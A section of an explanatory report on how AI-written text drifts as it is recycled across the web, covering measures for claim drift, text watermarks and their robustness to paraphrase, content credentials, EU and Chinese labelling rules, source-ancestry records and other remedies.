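Some tests look at how information moves from one message to the next. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) propose two measures. The first checks whether what one stage of a system sends is what the next stage receives. The second estimates how much a message helps to predict the next one, after allowing for the message before it. When they swapped responses with others from the same conversation, the second measure fell by about 90%, as it should.

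These measures might reveal that an agent has started to ignore its input, but Hafez and colleagues have not yet tested them as an alarm system. They would probably also miss the drift in the invented drug example. Each of those pages depends closely on the one before it, so the measures would look normal while the warning disappeared.

Following individual claims is the most direct way to see drift. For every version of a claim, a researcher could record the numbers, qualifiers, named sources and stance. The researcher should score stance separately because, in Liu's experiment, a false claim spread further while fewer articles endorsed it. The researcher should choose the claims at random before looking at how they changed. Otherwise, the sample will probably contain too many claims that already seemed to have drifted.

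Searching for exact wording would miss many copies. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 commercial tools that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. No tool kept more than 4 of 15 quoted passages word for word, but each kept at least 43 of 56 numbers. Numbers are better than phrases for finding copies, at least until a writer drops them. In the drug example, the last number disappeared in the second rewrite, so a researcher would have to match the later pages by meaning.

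### Telling drift from other causes

After finding a lasting change, researchers still have to find its cause. The table lists the main explanations other than drift and a comparison that could reveal each one.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would suggest this cause |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Subjects with and without new evidence | Wording changes only where the evidence did |
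| Model update | Old and new models answering from the same saved pages | The answers differ |
| Change in the scoring tool | Saved texts scored again | Their scores change |
| Covert campaign | The trend with each group of related publishers left out | The trend disappears without one group |

To check whether new evidence explains a trend toward more reassuring web pages, experts who haven't seen the pages could judge what the research supported at each date. They should work from original reports, since recent summaries may have drifted too. Subjects with no new research for years are a useful control. If pages about them become more reassuring as fast as pages about other subjects, new evidence is unlikely to explain the trend.

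If the model has been updated, separating its effect from that of the pages requires saved copies of the old pages and the old model. Suppose the old model gives reassuring answers 50% of the time from the old pages and 52% from the new ones, while the new model gives them 57% and 59% of the time. The model update then accounts for seven points of the nine-point rise, and the change in the pages accounts for two. But the new model may have learned its reassuring tone from pages that had already drifted, and this comparison would not reveal that.

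The models' habits may also have changed the pages without any feedback. A company that runs a shared memory for its agents could test this as Liu did, by giving some agents outside material instead of recycled articles, but nobody can split the whole web into two groups for such a test.

Investigators can look for a campaign by grouping pages by owner, shared wording and time of publication, then checking whether the trend remains when each group is left out in turn. If it disappears without one group, it is not slow drift. Even if it remains, it could still come from a campaign whose organisers used many accounts with no visible connection, so investigators can also compare similar products. If pages become more favourable to one company's drug but not to its competitors' drugs, and no new trial explains the difference, a campaign is more likely than a tendency shared by the models.

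## What would provenance records and other remedies fix?

Provenance is information about who or what made a text, when, and from which sources. Most current schemes record only whether an AI system was involved. This record could help a company keep its own models' answers out of its search results, but it can't show whether a page adds evidence or repeats what others have said. Records of sources could show this, although there is little evidence yet on how well they would work.

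### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. When several next words would do equally well, the software uses a secret key to influence which one the model picks. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it.

In a well-known scheme from 2023, the key and the preceding words determine a "green list", a part of the vocabulary that changes at every step. The software then makes the green words slightly more likely. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test. If the green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and G of a passage's m tokens are green, the score is

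z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of a passage's 200 tokens are green. Unmarked text would average 100 green tokens, and the denominator is 7.07, so the score is 4.2. Only about one unmarked passage in 75,000 would score that high. A 40-token passage with the same 65% of its tokens green would score 1.9, which about one unmarked passage in 25 would reach.

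According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark uses a key and the few preceding words, instead of a random number, to settle a choice such as "overcast" or "grey". The test then checks whether the choices match the key. Neither this method nor one that favours a list of words leaves much for a test to detect where only one word is right. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica".

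In OpenAI's tests, watermarks were easier to detect in longer passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company's detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics.

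According to the title of Rijo's paper, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. The green-list scheme shows why a modest edit can weaken detection so much. If each green list depends on the previous four words, a word still counts as evidence only if all five are unchanged. After random changes to a quarter of the words, just 24% of words meet that condition (0.75⁵). In the 200-token example, the surplus of 30 green tokens would shrink to about seven, and about one unmarked passage in six would score as high.

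*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) points out that the usual watermark score doesn't account for where the green tokens are. It proposes looking for stretches of text where the pattern has survived, which could help if a paraphrase leaves some sentences almost intact.

Slow drift often consists of edits too small for any of these tests to work on. When an agent changes "uncommon" to "rare" on a wiki page, the single word it chose is too short to contain a detectable pattern.

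### What can a company do with its own watermark?

A company can identify pages its own model wrote by testing for its watermark. This is more useful for AI search than a general AI-text detector, because a model's own answers caused the collapse in the simulations by Druck and Smith. A search system could exclude those pages or limit how many it gives the model.

Druck and Smith warn that a filter could fail even if it misses only a few articles, since a single self-authored article can trigger collapse. If ten such articles exist on a question and the detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Long articles should be easier to detect than 400-token passages, but edited articles would be harder.

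Watermarks can also leave traces in models trained on marked text. Sander and Fernandez (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, fine-tuned models on instructions that another model had partly written. With access to the trained model's parameters, they could detect the watermark (p < 0.00001) when only 5% of the training text carried it. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) adds that detection gets easier as a model fits the marked text more closely, and also depends on the model's size and the training method.

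The traces are harder to find from a model's output alone. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that they appear only in short word sequences that were in the marked training text, so the rest of the output dilutes them. This test also reveals contamination only after training, so a developer that wants to keep its own output out of a new training set would do better to test the documents beforehand.

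### Why signed credentials suit images better than text

A content credential is a signed note attached to a file, usually in the C2PA format. The signing software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file or the note. Some cameras and photo editors add these notes, and Anthropic adds them to image files that Claude creates.

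People usually share an image as a file, which can carry a provenance note. When someone pastes a paragraph into a wiki, they copy only the characters, so the note is lost. Images can also lose their notes through screenshots, re-saving and format conversion, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using credentials together with an invisible watermark, which can survive when the note is lost.

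A publisher could still sign a whole web page to help readers confirm that a copy is genuine. But the signature would show only who vouched for the page, so a valid signature on "The drug is generally safe" would not restore the missing heart warning.

### What the labelling rules require

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

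The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply, and Anthropic says about 190 organisations have signed. The law firm Freshfields notes that the code calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. But if OpenAI's results are typical, a detector would miss about a fifth of passages just over the 200-token threshold, even if nobody had edited them.

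Watermark coverage is also uneven. Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide. OpenAI is adding watermarks to eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU. Customers who use its models through the API (the interface for other companies' software) can turn them on anywhere. People who run a freely available model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Both companies restrict their detectors to approved organisations, so an ordinary wiki editor can't check a suspicious paragraph for a watermark.

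A separate EU rule requires visible labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) explains. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, no label is required if a person has genuinely reviewed the text, documented the review and taken legal responsibility for publishing it. An editor could review the last page of the invented drug example, find nothing false and publish it without a label.

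China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI providers to add visible labels to generated text and hidden ones to file metadata. Platforms must also check for the hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, but its marking requirements cover images, video and audio, so it does little about text.

Wikipedia relies on its editors' judgement instead of technical marks. Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as invented references or remarks addressed to a chatbot's user. A guideline adopted later that year told editors not to use language models to write new articles from scratch. These rules work well against careless pasting, but an editor who tidies the text and checks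 that the references exist will probably escape notice.

### Recording where claims came from

A source-ancestry record links a text to the texts it drew on. If one page summarises a trial and two others rewrite that summary, the record links all three to the same trial, so a reader or an agent can count the trial once. Later writers can also use the record to find the original.

Liu suggests recording which claims each rewrite altered as well as its sources. For the invented drug example, the record might look like this.

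| Page | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial report | "Two of 400" became "0.5%" |
| 2 | Page 1 | "0.5%" became "rare" |
| 3 | Page 2 | The subject widened from an irregular heartbeat to all serious side effects |
| 4 | Page 3 | The page no longer mentioned side effects and called the drug "generally safe" |

Someone who saw only page 4 could follow the links and find the two patients. An agent could do the same before writing page 5, which would interrupt the chain even if nobody corrected the earlier pages.

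Some evidence suggests that models could use such records. In a small medical test by Krishna and colleagues, labelling each report with its trial stopped GPT-5.5 from counting one trial twice. But the researchers supplied correct labels, while a web-wide system would have to get them from millions of writers. Yu and colleagues propose a "provenance graph" that would flag fluent pages with few attributions before they enter a search index, but they have not tested it.

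Agents could keep basic records with little extra work, because their software can already list the pages it put into the model's input. That list doesn't show which pages the model used, or whether a claim came from the model's parameters instead. If each writer reads eight pages and lists them all, a page could have 512 ancestors three steps back (8³). Nearly all pages on a subject might then seem related, and readers couldn't use the records to tell copies from independent reports. Records for individual claims would solve this problem, but would take more work, and a model that filled them in could make mistakes.

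### Archives and new observations

An archive of text from before late 2022 contains very little chatbot writing, and later models' output can't have changed it. Keeping such text in every training set helps against model collapse. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the decline.

Archive text needs to make up a larger share of the text if the models have a consistent bias. Suppose 10% of the archive supports a view, and each round of copying changes 5% of the statements supporting it to support the majority view instead. To keep the view's share at 8%, archive text would have to make up about 17% of every round. If copying changed only 1% of these statements, about 4% would be enough.

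An archive from 2022 can't describe a drug approved in 2024, so a commons also needs new observations. Paying for more articles wouldn't necessarily provide them because, as Liu notes, a community can have many publishers whose reports all share one origin. Funding trials, product tests and local reporting would help more. Rewriting a press release adds no evidence, even when a person does it, but an AI agent can add evidence by running a program and reporting the result.

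### Changing what gets ranked and published

A search engine could limit near-duplicates in its results. Suppose 45 of 50 pages on a subject derive from one report and the other five are independent. Ten results chosen at random would include, on average, nine of the 45. If the engine allowed only one page per origin, it could show all five independent pages and the best of the 45.

Druck and Smith list this remedy but have not tested it, and they note that it helps only if different information exists. A filter based on similar wording would also miss many derived pages. For example, the AI-written articles in the search experiment by Yu and colleagues could repeat the same claim in different words. Source-ancestry records would help a search engine group these pages.

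Ranking by quality works better against false pages than against repetition. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the language model ranker kept nearly all the deliberately false pages out of the top ten but filled most of it with well-made AI-written pages. With the keyword ranker BM25, which let more false pages through, answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yu and colleagues also warn that language model rankers are often too expensive to run in large search systems.

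Publication rules could reward text that passes a check, such as a working program or a claim traceable to a measurement. In theory, such filters preserve structure that ordinary recycling destroys. But Riis points out that if only finished successes get published, later models can learn from good proofs and working code, but not from the failed attempts that teach debugging and scientific exploration.

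The choice of standard matters too. Riis generated text from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and filtered out words likely to lead to a dead end. The model could then use its longest word patterns for longer, but the text became more repetitive. For factual writing, requiring editors to justify removing a qualifier or a number would address drift more directly than scoring overall quality.

### Limits on what agents write

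A company can keep its agents' notes in a separate workspace that its search tools ignore, and publish only what someone has checked. This would interrupt both the memory and search routes. It would also keep working notes off public sites, such as the wiki where agents left thousands of posts. But it would not stop a person from copying an error out of the workspace, or an agent from misreading a good source.

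Limiting how often agents may write slows drift. If every source of text slows down equally, the commons still reaches the same final state, only later. But if people keep adding observations at the old rate, those observations become a larger share of the text, and the final state improves.

Old notes could also expire automatically, though Liu's experiment suggests this isn't enough if the same error keeps arriving from elsewhere. Articles expired after two rounds, so by the end no writer's input included any of the early ones. The false claims persisted because outside material kept supplying them and the models wrote them into new articles.

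Removing false details from past articles had little overall effect in that experiment, but it helped in one case that Liu had used while developing the method. In each of two runs, GLM repeated an invented quotation in both of its articles when the recycled text contained it, and in neither after Liu removed it. DeepSeek stopped repeating the quotation in the first run but not in the second. With only two articles per condition, this is weak evidence that removing false details can help with some claims.

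Yu and colleagues suggest identifying and isolating agents that regularly publish unreliable text. This would help against a faulty agent, but in slow drift every agent may have a good record.

### The problem of human-written copies

The biggest weakness of any label for AI-written text is that a person can put a model's answer in their own words, as a blogger might with ChatGPT's list of the best films, which leaves no watermark to find. Druck and Smith note that something similar happened before chatbots, when writers all researched their articles from Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

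Labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry an AI mark after Claude has only cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect, but that Claude's translations will carry it because Claude chooses every word.

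| Page | Likely to carry an AI watermark? | Adds new evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's list of the best films, pasted into a blog | Yes | No |
| The same list, written up by hand | No | No |
| A doctor's own observations, translated by a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor's own observations, written by hand | No | Yes |

A filter that removed marked pages would keep the second page and delete the third. Both choices would be wrong if the goal is to preserve independent evidence.

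The best remedy is to track where a claim came from rather than who worded it. The film blogger probably wouldn't record ChatGPT as a source, so provenance records would not reveal every copy. But a system could still check whether the article traces back to a survey, review or first-hand account, and give it less weight if it doesn't. This works better for claims about a drug's side effects, where the evidence is patients and measurements, than for claims about the best films, where a critic's opinion may be the only evidence.

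### Privacy, anonymity and small publishers

Watermarks raise fewer privacy problems than source records. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, and OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal prompts or conversations. A full source record could show what a writer had been reading. It might reveal that a journalist had a leaked document or that a doctor's agent had consulted a patient's notes. A record could mark such a source as private, but readers would then have to trust the publisher's description of it. The EU code recommends extra metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data, according to the law firm PLMJ.

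Anonymous writers have more to lose from signatures, because a signature is useful mainly if readers know who made it. Labelling rules can also create records about people. China's measures let users ask for text without a visible label, but the provider must then keep, for at least six months, a log that identifies them.

Small companies face legal costs as well. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes that the EU's penalties allow some proportionality for small and medium-sized companies, but that national authorities may interpret the duties differently. For a local news site or a hobbyist, search rankings may matter more than fines. If search engines favoured pages with complete source records, a content farm whose software produces those records automatically could outrank a resident who has none for what they saw at a council meeting.

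Search engines could reduce this unfairness by treating a missing record as a sign of uncertainty rather than proof of copying. For instance, if they assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of unrecorded pages, the resident's report would still carry some weight, but a hundred unrecorded copies would count as only about two sources.
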